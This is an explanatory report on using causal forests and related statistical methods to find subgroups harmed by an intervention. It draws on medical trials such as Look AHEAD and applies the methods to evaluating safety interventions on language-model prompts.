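The analysis starts from a table with one row per prompt. Each row has the prompt's traits $X_i$, an outcome $Y_i$ such as a quality score for the response, and a marker $T_i$, which is 1 if the model had the intervention and 0 if it did not. Ordinary random forests, which make predictions by averaging many decision trees, then estimate two quantities:

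- $m(x)$ is the expected outcome for prompts with traits $x$, averaged over responses with and without the intervention.
- $e(x)$ is the probability that a prompt with those traits received the intervention.

The predictions for each prompt come only from trees that were not trained on it. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values leaves two residuals, $Y_i - \hat m(X_i)$ and $T_i - \hat e(X_i)$.

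The outcome residual removes level disparities. If a model always does worse in Portuguese than in English, $m(x)$ is lower for Portuguese, and subtracting it removes the gap. The remaining variation comes from the intervention and from noise.

The treatment residual matters when assignment was not random, such as when a company tried a new system prompt mainly on medical requests. In simulations where assignment depended on the traits and the treatment did nothing, Athey and colleagues found that using residuals cut the forest's mean squared error by 75% to 88%. When assignment was random, residuals made almost no difference. In an experiment, the developer knows the assignment probability and can supply it to the forest. No method can estimate an effect for a kind of prompt that always or never received the intervention.

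### Growing one tree

Each tree divides a random subsample of the prompts into two halves. One half determines how the tree splits the prompts into groups, and the other half supplies the estimates for those groups. Statisticians call this honest splitting.

Suppose the half used to choose the splits contains these eight invented prompts. Each had an even chance of receiving the intervention, and a grader scored the responses from 0 to 10.

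| Prompt | Language | Topic | Intervention | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Coding | Yes | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 2 | English | Coding | No | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | English | Medical | Yes | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| 4 | English | Medical | No | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | Portuguese | Coding | Yes | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 6 | Portuguese | Coding | No | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | Portuguese | Medical | Yes | 5 | 3 | −2 |
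| 8 | Portuguese | Medical | No | 5 | 7 | +2 |

In this balanced example, a group's estimated effect is its mean residual with the intervention minus its mean residual without it. Across all eight prompts, the estimated effect is a gain of 0.75 points.

The algorithm tries each available trait as a way to split the prompts. For a split into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts with estimated effects $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$, it looks for the largest value of

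$$\Delta = \frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}\,(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)^2$$

In practice, the software uses a close approximation that is faster to compute. Splitting by language gives effects of +3 in English and −1.5 in Portuguese, so $\Delta$ is $0.25 \times 4.5^2$, or about 5.1. Splitting by topic gives effects of +2 for coding and −0.5 for medicine, so $\Delta$ is about 1.6. The tree splits by language because that gives the larger $\Delta$.

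It then repeats the search within each language. The effect in English is +3 for both topics, so another split would gain nothing. In Portuguese, the effect is +1 for coding and −4 for medicine, so the tree splits again. It ends with three groups, or leaves: English, Portuguese coding and Portuguese medicine.

The apparent four-point loss is probably exaggerated. It comes from two prompts, which the tree grouped separately because their effect looked unusual. Honest splitting deals with this by discarding the estimates from the first half, sorting the other half into the same leaves and estimating the effects again. Suppose those eight prompts have the same mix of traits and show effects of +2.5 for English, +0.5 for Portuguese coding and −1 for Portuguese medicine. The estimated loss is then one point instead of four. In a real analysis, each leaf would contain more prompts.

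### Combining the trees

A forest may contain thousands of trees. They differ because each one draws its own subsample and considers a random selection of traits at each split. As *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) explains, the forest does not average the trees' estimates. It uses the trees to measure how similar each prompt in the data is to the kind of prompt in question. If $L_b(x)$ is the set of estimation prompts that share a leaf with traits $x$ in tree $b$, and there are $B$ trees, the weight of prompt $i$ is

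$$\alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}$$

The estimated CATE comes from a weighted regression of the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)^2}$$

Suppose a forest has two trees, the one above and another that splits only by language, and both use the same estimation prompts. For a new medical question in Portuguese, the first tree gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the two Portuguese medical prompts. The second gives 1/4 to each of the four Portuguese prompts. The forest averages these weights, so each medical prompt gets 3/8 and each coding prompt gets 1/8. The estimated effect is $0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 0.5$, or about −0.6.

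This estimate is steadier than the first tree's because it uses four prompts instead of two. But the gain on coding prompts pulls it closer to zero. A forest can therefore understate the harm to a small group if similar groups benefit.

### Inputs for a language-model test

A brief search in December 2026 found no published study that had used a causal forest to look for people or prompts harmed by a safety intervention. Researchers have applied related causal methods to language models. *RAW* (2026) proposes a way to measure refusal aversion in deployed models, and *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a causal approach to improving prompts. A developer using a causal forest would have to adapt it from medicine and the social sciences, starting with the choice of traits.

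| Possible input | Use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language, topic and length of the prompt | Yes | The user fixes them before the model responds |
| Embedding features (numbers that represent the prompt's meaning) | Yes, from a separate model | The intervention cannot change them |
| Baseline refusal probability | Yes, from separate runs without the intervention | It describes the model before the change |
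| Length or tone of the response, or whether it is a refusal | No | The intervention can change them |
| Activations of the model with the intervention | No | The intervention can change them |
| The user's later messages | No | They depend on the response |

A causal forest should not be given inputs that the intervention can change, because they can create false subgroups. For example, if responses are grouped by tone, an added disclaimer can move a response into a different group. This can change the average outcome of both groups even if no response's outcome has changed, which is known as the Will Rogers phenomenon.

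Baseline refusal probability is probably one of the most useful inputs, because prompts near the refusal threshold are the most likely to change. But the developer needs to estimate it from baseline runs separate from those used for the comparison, or random variation can look like an effect. Suppose a model randomly refuses each of a set of harmless prompts half the time, and an intervention does nothing. In the next run, the model will answer about half of the prompts it refused in the baseline run, which looks like a 50-point improvement, and refuse about half of those it answered, which looks like a 50-point loss.

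Embeddings present a different problem because they often contain hundreds of numbers, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of traits. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the effect can vary in any reasonably smooth way with $d$ traits, then in the worst case the error shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $N$ is the sample size. At that rate, halving the error would take 16 times as much data with two traits and 4,096 times as much with ten.

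A developer could reduce an embedding to a few broad dimensions, group the prompts into topics, or screen the traits first. Sverdrup and colleagues had 410 traits for 2,542 soldiers and kept the quarter that were most important for predicting the outcome. The smaller set ranked the soldiers by treatment effect about as well as the full set.

### Checking the estimates

A causal forest estimates the intervention's effect on each prompt, and those estimates will vary even if the true effect does not. *HTE I*, an online tutorial on the method, warns against treating a wide spread of estimates as evidence of real differences, because the spread may be noise. A narrow spread doesn't prove that the effect is uniform either, since there may be too little data to detect differences.

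A more reliable approach is to estimate average effects in groups of prompts, using a doubly robust score for each prompt:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\tau(X_i) + \frac{T_i - \hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\Big(Y_i - \hat m(X_i) - \big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)\hat\tau(X_i)\Big)$$

The score is the forest's estimate, corrected using its prediction error. Suppose the forest estimates an effect of −0.6 for a prompt whose expected outcome is 5, and the prompt had an even chance of receiving the intervention. The predicted outcome with the intervention is then 4.7. If the prompt received the intervention and the actual outcome is 3, the error is −1.7. The formula doubles this error and adds it to the estimate, giving a score of −4.0.

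A single score is very noisy, but the mean score over a subgroup estimates the subgroup's average effect well. This estimate is accurate in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the assignment probabilities are correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust. In a randomised experiment, the developer knows the assignment probabilities, so a poor forest makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

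The calibration test checks whether the variation in the forest's estimates corresponds to real variation in the effect. It fits the regression

$$Y_i - \hat m(X_i) = a\,\bar\tau\,\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big) + b\,\big(\hat\tau(X_i) - \bar\tau\big)\big(T_i - \hat e(X_i)\big) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the mean of the estimates. If $b$ is close to 1, the estimated differences are about the right size. If it is close to 0, they are mostly noise.

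*Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) applied the test to simulated data on 10,391 students in 76 schools. The data were based on a trial in American high schools of a way to encourage students to believe that intelligence can develop. The intervention had a clear average benefit, but $b$ was only 0.32, with a standard error of 0.31, so there was no good evidence that the differences in effect estimated by the forest were real.

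When they ignored which school each student attended, the variance of the estimates was almost six times as large, and the calibration test appeared to find clear differences. That evidence disappeared when they tested the estimates on schools that the forest had not used. The forest had learned the peculiarities of individual schools, which did not help predict effects at other schools.

Many safety benchmarks have a similar structure. Goyal and Daumé, for example, combined 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial framings. If a developer treats these 2,500 prompts as independent, the forest's estimates could reflect the peculiarities of one framing rather than a general pattern. To avoid this, the developer can sample whole framings for each tree and test the estimates on framings that the forest has not used.

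Another check splits the prompts at the median estimated effect and compares the average effect in the two halves. Athey and Wager described it as a rough guide, since the same data help form the groups and estimate their effects. In *Note on testing for heterogeneity with grf*, Coppock and Offer-Westort (2025) later simulated experiments in which five traits influenced the outcome but the treatment had no effect on anyone. The check found significant differences far too often, and the problem grew worse with larger samples.

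False findings returned to the expected rate only when Coppock and Offer-Westort completely separated ranking from effect estimation. They trained one forest on each half of the data, ranked each half with the other half's forest, and estimated each half's effects with its own forest. Ranking each half with a forest trained on the other half was not enough by itself, because the model used for ranking still influenced the scores.

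### Ranking prompts by predicted effect

With separate test data, an analyst can sort cases into groups by predicted effect and measure the actual effect in each group. Sverdrup and colleagues did this in a study of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among American soldiers in Afghanistan. They used low combat stress as the treatment and high combat stress as the control, trained a forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. Lower stress made almost no difference to the rate of PTSD in the quarter of the test group with the lowest predicted effects, but a large difference in the quarter with the highest.

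The choice of four groups is arbitrary, and the targeting operator characteristic (TOC) curve avoids it. For every share $q$ of the test set, the curve shows how much the effect in the top-ranked share exceeds the average:

$$\text{TOC}(q) = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0) \mid i \text{ is in the top share } q] - \text{ATE}$$

Among the 20% of soldiers with the highest predicted effects, the actual effect was about 11 percentage points above average. The area under the whole curve was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.028, giving a p-value of 0.02 for the hypothesis that the ranking is uninformative.

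A forest may be unnecessary if a simple ranking works as well. Sverdrup and colleagues got an area of 0.065 when they ranked soldiers by predicted risk of PTSD, and 0.068 when they ranked them only by a total score for recent symptoms. A developer might find that baseline refusal probability ranks prompts as well as a forest does.

A significant TOC result does not show that any effect is negative, so a developer looking for harm should rank the prompts from lowest to highest predicted effect and check whether the actual effect in the lowest group is below zero.

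A Qini curve makes harm easier to see by plotting the total benefit of treating only the highest-ranked cases against the number treated. In the soldier study, keeping the 500 highest-ranked soldiers away from high combat stress would prevent about 90 cases of PTSD. If soldiers were chosen at random, about 1,300 would have to be kept away to prevent as many.

If an intervention harms some cases and the ranking is accurate, the Qini curve rises and then falls. In the invented test set of 1,000 prompts, the curve would rise to 90 extra safe responses as the developer applied the intervention to the English prompts, then fall to 60 once the intervention also covered the second language.

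### Repeated splitting with any learner

Dividing the data once into training and test sets leaves the result partly to chance, because a different division might identify different groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues address this with a procedure that works for any machine-learning method, including forests and neural networks:

1. Divide the data at random into an auxiliary sample and a main sample.
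2. Train the method on the auxiliary sample to predict the effect for each case.
3. Rank the cases in the main sample by predicted effect and sort them into groups, such as fifths.
4. In the main sample, estimate the average effect in each group, run a calibration test, and compare the traits of the most and least affected groups.
5. Repeat with many random divisions, and report the median of each estimate, p-value and end of the confidence interval.

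The procedure does not require accurate predictions. If they are poor, the groups will have similar effects and the calibration coefficient will be near zero. In one example, a random forest predicted varying effects even though the true effect was zero for everyone. Rescaling those predictions by their calibration result cut their typical error by 68%.

Using medians weakens the statistical guarantees somewhat. Under the weaker of the two sets of conditions the paper considers, a nominal 95% interval contains the median group effect across divisions at least 90% of the time in large samples. The intervals were more reliable than this in the researchers' simulations, so they recommend using the intervals without adjustment.

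They applied the procedure to an experiment on childhood vaccination in the Indian state of Haryana. In 25 villages, families received small incentives and text-message reminders, and well-connected local people shared information about vaccination. Another 78 villages were controls. In the control villages, an average of 7.3 children per village received a measles vaccine each month. The program raised that number by about 2.8.

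The table shows the median results over 250 random divisions, using the two learners that best captured the variation in effects.

| Villages | Elastic net (95% interval) | Neural network (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected fifth | +13.2 (8.2 to 18.7) | +11.2 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| Least affected fifth | −8.0 (−13.4 to −2.6) | −6.6 (−10.4 to −2.8) |

The programme therefore appears to have reduced vaccination in a fifth of the villages. These villages already had higher vaccination rates. According to the elastic net, 24% of older children there had received the measles vaccine by 15 months, compared with 13% in the villages that benefited most. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that small incentives and social pressure may have undermined parents' existing motivation, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

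The evidence of harm is weaker than the intervals suggest, because a fifth of 103 villages is about 21, and only about five of those would have received the programme. The researchers also had no prior reason to expect a loss in these villages, so the finding needs replication.

A random forest captured the variation in effects least well of the four learners tested. It scored 25 on a calibration-based measure of fit, compared with 68 for the elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients. A developer should therefore compare a causal forest with simpler methods.

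### Important traits and missed strata

The grf software also reports the importance of each trait, based on how often the trees split on it. This measure does not identify the cause of a difference in effects. If two traits are closely correlated, the trees may split on one and not the other, so a trait with low importance can still be strongly related to the effect. *HTE I* recommends comparing the average of every trait across groups ranked by predicted effect.

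Even a direct comparison may not separate correlated traits. In the soldier study, Sverdrup and colleagues tested four measures of symptoms, including anxiety. Each significantly predicted the effect when tested alone, but none did when all four were included in one model.

Prompt traits are also correlated with each other. If the Portuguese prompts in a test set are poor translations, a forest may split on language even though the real problem is unclear wording. The Portuguese prompts would still be a harmed subgroup in that test set, but adding Portuguese training data might not fix the problem.

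A forest can also miss a small stratum. Because the splitting rule multiplies the squared difference in effect by $n_1 n_2/(n_1+n_2)^2$, it favours groups of similar size. Suppose a stratum makes up 2% of the prompts, and an intervention's effect is 40 percentage points worse there than in the rest. Separating that stratum gives a $\Delta$ of $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 40^2$, or about 31. A split into two halves whose effects differ by only 12 points gives 36, so the tree would choose that split instead.

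The theory behind the method also requires each split to leave a minimum share of the prompts on each side. If the minimum is 5%, a tree can't separate a 2% stratum in its first split. It can do so in a later split if the stratum makes up at least 5% of the prompts being split, for example after an earlier split has isolated medical prompts.

By then, few prompts may be left. In a test set of 2,000 prompts, a 2% stratum has 40. A tree that draws half the data gets about 20 of these, and honest splitting uses 10 to determine the splits and 10 to estimate the effect. Only about five of each 10 would have received the intervention. Running every prompt with and without the intervention would help, and would also allow a simpler regression on the differences.

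A test of a group chosen in advance can detect a difference that a general search misses. In the school data, the calibration test found no clear variation in the effect, but the trial's researchers had already planned to ask whether the effect depended on students' existing beliefs about intelligence. Athey and Wager tested this directly and found a smaller benefit in schools where more students believed that intelligence is fixed ($p = 0.003$). The result would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction, but they took it seriously because it was one of only two hypotheses specified beforehand. A developer worried about medical questions in Portuguese should name that group before the test and include enough of those prompts to estimate its effect directly.

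## Do the subgroups that these methods find hold up?

Several research teams have searched for subgroups in Look AHEAD, an American trial of diet and exercise for people with type 2 diabetes. They used largely the same data but disagreed about whom the programme harmed.

### Five searches of one trial

The Look AHEAD trial randomly assigned 5,145 overweight or obese adults with type 2 diabetes, about half to an intensive programme of calorie limits, exercise and counselling, and the rest to occasional classes about diabetes. The main outcome was a first heart attack, stroke, hospital stay for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) or death from cardiovascular causes. *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events* (Bancks, Pilla and colleagues, 2024) gives the overall hazard ratio as 0.95 (0.83–1.09). The investigators stopped the programme after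 a median of 9.6 years because it was not reducing these events.

In a press release, Mount Sinai (2017), a medical centre in New York, reported evidence that this average hid a benefit for most participants and harm to a small subgroup. Its researchers trained a causal forest on a random half of the participants and tested the resulting subgroups on the other half.

Four later teams used other methods:

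- De Vries, Dorresteijn and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity of treatment effects from an intensive lifestyle weight loss intervention*, fitted a regression in which every trait could change the programme's effect. They then sorted participants into quarters by predicted benefit.
- Coonan, Schnell and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Bayesian credible subgroups method to identify populations benefiting from treatment*, used a regression that starts from the assumption that large differences in effect are unlikely.
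- Bancks and colleagues tested a single interaction, with HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that is higher when diabetes is poorly controlled.
- Komura, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, used a Bayesian causal forest and then a simple decision tree to turn its estimates into four groups.

The table gives hazard ratios or changes in the percentage of people who had an event, with 95% intervals.

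| Analysis | Benefit | Harm | Separate test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | HbA1c of 6.8% or more, or lower HbA1c with good self-rated health: 3.5 points fewer events (0.2 to 6.7) | HbA1c below 6.8% with poor self-rated health: 7.4 points more (0.6 to 14.2) | Yes |
| De Vries and colleagues | Quarter with the most predicted benefit: 0.64 (0.49–0.83) | Quarter with the least: 1.37 (1.09–1.73) | No |
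| Coonan and colleagues | Sufficient evidence for under 0.5% of participants | Sufficient evidence of harm or no effect for under 2% | No |
| Bancks and colleagues | Two lowest fifths of HbA1c (up to 6.8%): 0.68 (0.53–0.88) and 0.80 (0.66–0.96) | Highest fifth (8.2% or more): 1.27 (1.02–1.58) | No |
| Komura and colleagues | No cardiovascular disease and HbA1c below 7%: 3.2 points fewer events (0.8 to 5.7) | Earlier heart attack: 9.8 points more (from 1.5 fewer to 21.0 more) | No |

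### Where the findings conflict

The analyses disagree most clearly about people with poorly controlled diabetes. The 2017 analysis puts someone with an HbA1c of 9% in the group that benefits, but Bancks and colleagues put the same person in the fifth of participants for whom the programme increased cardiovascular events. The analyses also disagree about someone with an HbA1c of 6%, no cardiovascular disease and poor self-rated health. The 2017 analysis puts this person in the harmed group, while the two most recent analyses put them in groups that benefit.

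Some of this conflict comes from how the researchers drew the groups. The group that benefited in the 2017 analysis contains 86% of the people in the test half, including those with low HbA1c and good self-rated health. Coonan and colleagues note that the 2017 researchers also found a significant benefit in this healthier subgroup alone. The gain in the larger group therefore doesn't show that people with an HbA1c of 9% benefited. Similarly, the average benefit that Bancks and colleagues found at low HbA1c could hide harm to a minority in poor health.

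The event rates make that harm doubtful. In the 2017 test half, 16% of people on the programme had a cardiovascular event, both in the supposedly harmed group and in the rest. The difference came from the controls, where 8% of the supposedly harmed group had an event, compared with 19% of the rest. Low HbA1c explains part of that gap, since Bancks and colleagues report rates of 11.2% and 15.5% in the two lowest fifths, with both arms combined. But poor self-rated health is unlikely to protect people from heart attacks. Only 15 of the 179 controls in the group had an event, so their low rate may be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.003 also looks too small, because the confidence interval implies about 0.03.

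De Vries and colleagues' result has a different weakness, which is that they tested their model on the same 4,901 participants they fitted it to. Suppose the programme had a hazard ratio of 0.95 for everyone, and researchers fitted interactions with 20 irrelevant, uncorrelated traits to data with about 800 events. If they then sorted the same people into quarters by predicted benefit, the quarters would typically show hazard ratios of about 0.64, 0.86, 1.05 and 1.42. De Vries and colleagues reported 0.64, 0.81, 1.13 and 1.37. They used a penalty to shrink the model's coefficients, but shrinking them all equally would leave the ranking unchanged. The four ratios alone are therefore not good evidence of real differences, though the resemblance does not prove that the finding is noise.

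It is also hard to tell which participants their model predicts will benefit most. *Intensive lifestyle intervention in Look-AHEAD* (2019), a summary by the education site PACE-CME, lists good diabetes control among the traits associated with benefit. But it also reports higher HbA1c, which indicates worse control, in the quarter with the most predicted benefit than in the quarter with the least.

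Other disagreements reflect different questions or outcomes. The 2017 researchers concluded that about 85% of participants belonged to a group that benefited on average. Coonan and colleagues instead looked for combinations of age, sex, HbA1c and self-rated health that they could be at least 80% sure all benefited. Their figure of under 0.5% means that the data could not settle the question for nearly everyone. It is not an estimate of how many people the programme helped.

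Their paper is also inconsistent about who benefits. In the text, the people who benefit are middle-aged women with poor self-rated health and poorly controlled diabetes, but the regression coefficients imply that the benefit shrinks as HbA1c rises and grows as self-rated health improves.

Komura and colleagues' results mostly fit those of Bancks and colleagues. Among people without cardiovascular disease whose HbA1c was 7% or more, they estimated 1.5 points more events with the programme, though the interval included zero. They counted only events in the first seven years, and this shorter follow-up left less time for a difference to appear. In Bancks and colleagues' highest fifth, the two arms did not separate until after about three years. Komura and colleagues describe the effect on people with an earlier heart attack as detrimental, but that group had only 281 people and its interval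 also included zero.

These later analyses used the same participants, so their agreement is not replication. If people with low HbA1c did better in the programme by chance, every method could find the same pattern.

### Seventeen methods and two stroke trials

Stronger evidence comes from testing predictions on people whose data were not used to train the model. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, using two trials of aspirin after a stroke, one with 19,435 patients in 16 countries and one with 21,106 in China. They trained 17 methods on two thirds of the patients in a trial and tested them on the remaining third. They also trained the methods on one trial and tested them on the other.

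One of their measures, c-for-benefit, pairs treated and untreated patients with similar predictions, then checks whether the pairs with more predicted benefit also show more actual benefit. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results from the international trial, where the outcome was death or dependency after six months.

| Method | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
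| Separate random forests for treated and untreated patients | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |

The pair of random forests had fit the noise in the training data almost perfectly. On another measure, 14 of the 16 methods with a score predicted effects in the test patients worse than a model that assumed the same effect for everyone. The causal forest was one of the two exceptions, but it scored only 0.053, where 1 is perfect. Every method also failed when Chen and colleagues moved from one trial to the other.

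Most of the models had nevertheless produced plausible-looking estimates in which aspirin helped some patients and harmed others. They also predicted the patients' outcomes well, but a model can accurately predict which patients will die without identifying those whose deaths a treatment would prevent.

### Potassium and septic shock

Simpler methods can find the same trait as a causal forest, sometimes with stronger evidence. In *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025) compared three approaches on VANISH, an English trial of 408 patients with septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Within 28 days, 30.9% of patients given early vasopressin had died, compared with 27.5% of those given norepinephrine, the standard drug, but the difference was not statistically significant.

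The researchers first tested each trait's interaction with treatment in a separate regression. Vasopressin did worse in patients with higher blood potassium ($p = 0.0004$), a result that would survive a Bonferroni correction for up to 125 tests. A penalised regression containing all the traits kept the potassium interaction and four others.

The causal forest also split on potassium more often than on any other trait, but its overall test for varying effects gave a p-value of 0.124. Van Vogt and colleagues divided the patients at the average cut-off from those splits, 4.68 millimoles per litre. Vasopressin lowered survival by 25.7 percentage points (interval 14.6 to 36.8) in patients above that level, while survival in those below it was 6.9 points higher with vasopressin, with an interval that included zero.

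A 26-point loss would be a very large harm, but the estimate is probably too high because Van Vogt and colleagues used the same patients to choose the cut-off and to measure the effect. They warn that the intervals may also be too narrow. Judging from the average effect, only about a third of the patients had potassium above the cut-off. All three methods identified the same trait, which is worth testing in another trial, but this match adds little evidence because all three were applied to the same 408 people.

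### Small differences and small samples

A method may find no reliable subgroups because a treatment affects everyone in much the same way. In that case, a good method should produce the scores close to 0.5 seen in the stroke trials.

Even a perfect model can have a c-for-benefit close to 0.5 when treatment effects vary. Suppose 60% of untreated patients have a bad outcome, and a treatment cuts this to 50% in half of all patients and does nothing for the others. A model that sorted the two halves perfectly would score only about 0.56. If the treatment cut the rate only to 57% in that half, the model would score about 0.52, close to what the Bayesian causal forest achieved. No model could approach 1 in such a trial, although Chen and colleagues say that scores closer to 1 indicate a better fit. This limit does not explain a fall from 0.972 in training patients to 0.491 in test patients.

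Another possible reason, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the stroke trials did not record the traits that change aspirin's effect. But the causal forest also performed poorly in their simulations of 20,000 patients, where the effect did depend on recorded traits. Logistic regression did well in those simulations, though it had an advantage because the researchers generated the data with a logistic model.

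Many trials are also too small. *Causal Forests in Practice* applied a causal forest to a Canadian trial of food subsidies with 263 participants and detected no variation in the effect on diet. The calibration coefficient was 0.44, where 1 is ideal ($p = 0.27$). Look AHEAD was much larger but still small for detecting modest harm. Suppose a programme raises the event rate from 13% to 16% in a subgroup that makes up 15% of participants. A trial would need nearly 29,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that harm, even if the researchers named the subgroup in advance.

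Bouvier (2024) recommends pooling several trials because models built on a single trial risk either overfitting or missing traits that matter. Edward, Josey and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events*, analysed two diabetes trials and found a subgroup with a similar benefit in both. Data-driven subgroups can therefore be consistent across trials, although this example concerns a benefit, not a harm.

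Researchers can also ask less detailed questions. DiazOrdaz notes in *ML for CATEs* that statisticians lack confidence bands that are reliable across all combinations of traits, and suggests asking instead whether the effect varies at all and what the people with the largest effects have in common. These group-level answers are more precise than predictions for individuals, but researchers still need separate data to define the groups.

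### Rating a finding with ICEMAN

In 2020, Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN), a checklist for judging whether a difference in effect between subgroups is credible. Its version for randomised trials has five main questions. The table shows them applied to Bancks and colleagues' finding on HbA1c.

| Question | Answer for HbA1c in Look AHEAD |
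|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance? | No. They planned the analysis after the trial, and the idea came from their earlier study of the same participants. |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | Not independently. The earlier study used the same trial, and the 2017 analysis of that trial suggested a different pattern. |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Yes. The p-value was below 0.0001. |
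| Did they test only a few traits or allow for the number tested? | Not clearly. This paper tested one trait, but researchers had already searched the trial several times. |
| If the trait is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Yes. The main test used the full range of HbA1c. |

Under ICEMAN, a finding that clearly fails two questions usually rates no higher than low credibility. This finding clearly fails the first and arguably the fourth, so a low rating is reasonable. The number of tests is probably not its main weakness. Komura and colleagues had 47 traits to search, but multiplying a p-value of 0.0001 by 47 still gives less than 0.005.

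The evidence that the programme harmed people with high HbA1c is weaker than the evidence that its effect varied. In a Gail-Simon test on the five HbA1c groups, the highest fifth contributes about 4.6 to the evidence of harm, below the threshold of 6.50. The next fifth adds little because its mean HbA1c is 7.7%, where Bancks and colleagues estimate that the effect changes direction.

The mechanism is unclear too. Only 31% of programme participants in the highest fifth had lost at least 7% of their weight by the second year, compared with 46% in the lowest. That could explain a smaller benefit but not a harm. High HbA1c might instead indicate more advanced diabetes, since people in the highest fifth had had the disease longer and were more likely to use insulin. However, *Impact of eligibility for diabetes remission on response to intensive lifestyle intervention* compared Look AHEAD participants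 who had had diabetes for six years or less and did not use insulin with the others. The programme's effect on cardiovascular disease did not differ between the two groups.

The programme may not have been harmful overall for people with high HbA1c. In the fifth of participants with the highest HbA1c, those in the programme had more heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for angina than the controls, but fewer deaths, both from cardiovascular disease and from any cause. The main outcome counts a first hospital stay for angina the same as a death. Participants and their doctors also knew who was in the programme. Bancks and colleagues suggest that closer medical attention may have led doctors to detect milder events earlier, in which case some of the apparent harm would be due to better diagnosis.

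## How should a language-model evaluation be designed to find harmed inputs?

A developer can estimate a safety intervention's effect on a single prompt with a paired design, running the prompt through the language model many times with the intervention and many times without it. Researchers cannot settle the disagreements about Look AHEAD this way, because they cannot send the same participants back to the start and withhold the programme.

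### Why a trial can only bound the fraction harmed

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that a trial in which each person receives only one treatment generally cannot determine the fraction harmed, however many people take part. Suppose half the visitors to a website click a button, whether they see the old design or a new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have caused every visitor who would not have clicked before to click and stopped every visitor who would have.

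A trial can still set limits. Let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ be the shares of people with traits $x$ who have a good outcome without and with the treatment. Kallus shows that the fraction harmed lies in this range, and that the data alone cannot narrow it further:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_0(X) - \mu_1(X),\, 0)] \;\le\; \text{fraction harmed} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\min(\mu_0(X),\, 1 - \mu_1(X))]$$

The lower limit counts only the net losses in strata that did worse on average. The upper limit assumes that, of the people who had a bad outcome on the treatment, as many as possible would have done well without it.

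The range of possible harm rates is often wide. In the RECOVERY trial, 25.7% of patients died with usual care and 22.9% with dexamethasone. Ignoring sampling error, those rates are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0% to 22.9% of patients. At the upper end, it would also have saved 25.7%.

Knowing people's traits can narrow the range of possible values for the fraction harmed. In the invented test set of 1,000 prompts, safe responses rose from 81% to 87% overall, so the fraction harmed is between 0% and 13%. When the developer analyzes each language separately, the lower limit rises to 3%, because responses to at least 30 of the 100 second-language prompts must have changed from safe to unsafe.

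Doctors can learn more about how a patient responds to treatments by giving that patient the same ones repeatedly. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* describes a trial in which each patient takes all four first-line drugs for high blood pressure, one at a time, and then repeats two of them. Without the repeats, the researchers could not tell a patient's response to a drug from a change of season or daily variation. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on personalised medicine, explains that such trials are rare because they are long and expensive and may be unethical. They also rely on one treatment wearing off before the next begins, and they cannot be used to study an outcome such as death.

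A language model can answer the same prompt again with no memory of its previous answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts this with medical treatments, which doctors cannot undo to obtain another independent result. Because responses are partly random, each prompt $i$ has a probability of getting a safe response, $s_i(0)$ without the intervention and $s_i(1)$ with it. The intervention's effect on that prompt is $\tau_i = s_i(1) - s_i(0)$. The fraction harmed is the share of prompts with $\tau_i < 0$, which a developer can estimate with enough runs.

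### How chance imitates harm

Finding harmed inputs requires more than one run per prompt in each arm. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, with or without the intervention. The chance that its response is safe without the intervention and unsafe with it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. On a benchmark of 1,000 such prompts, about 90 would appear to get worse and about 90 others would appear to improve, although the intervention had no effect.

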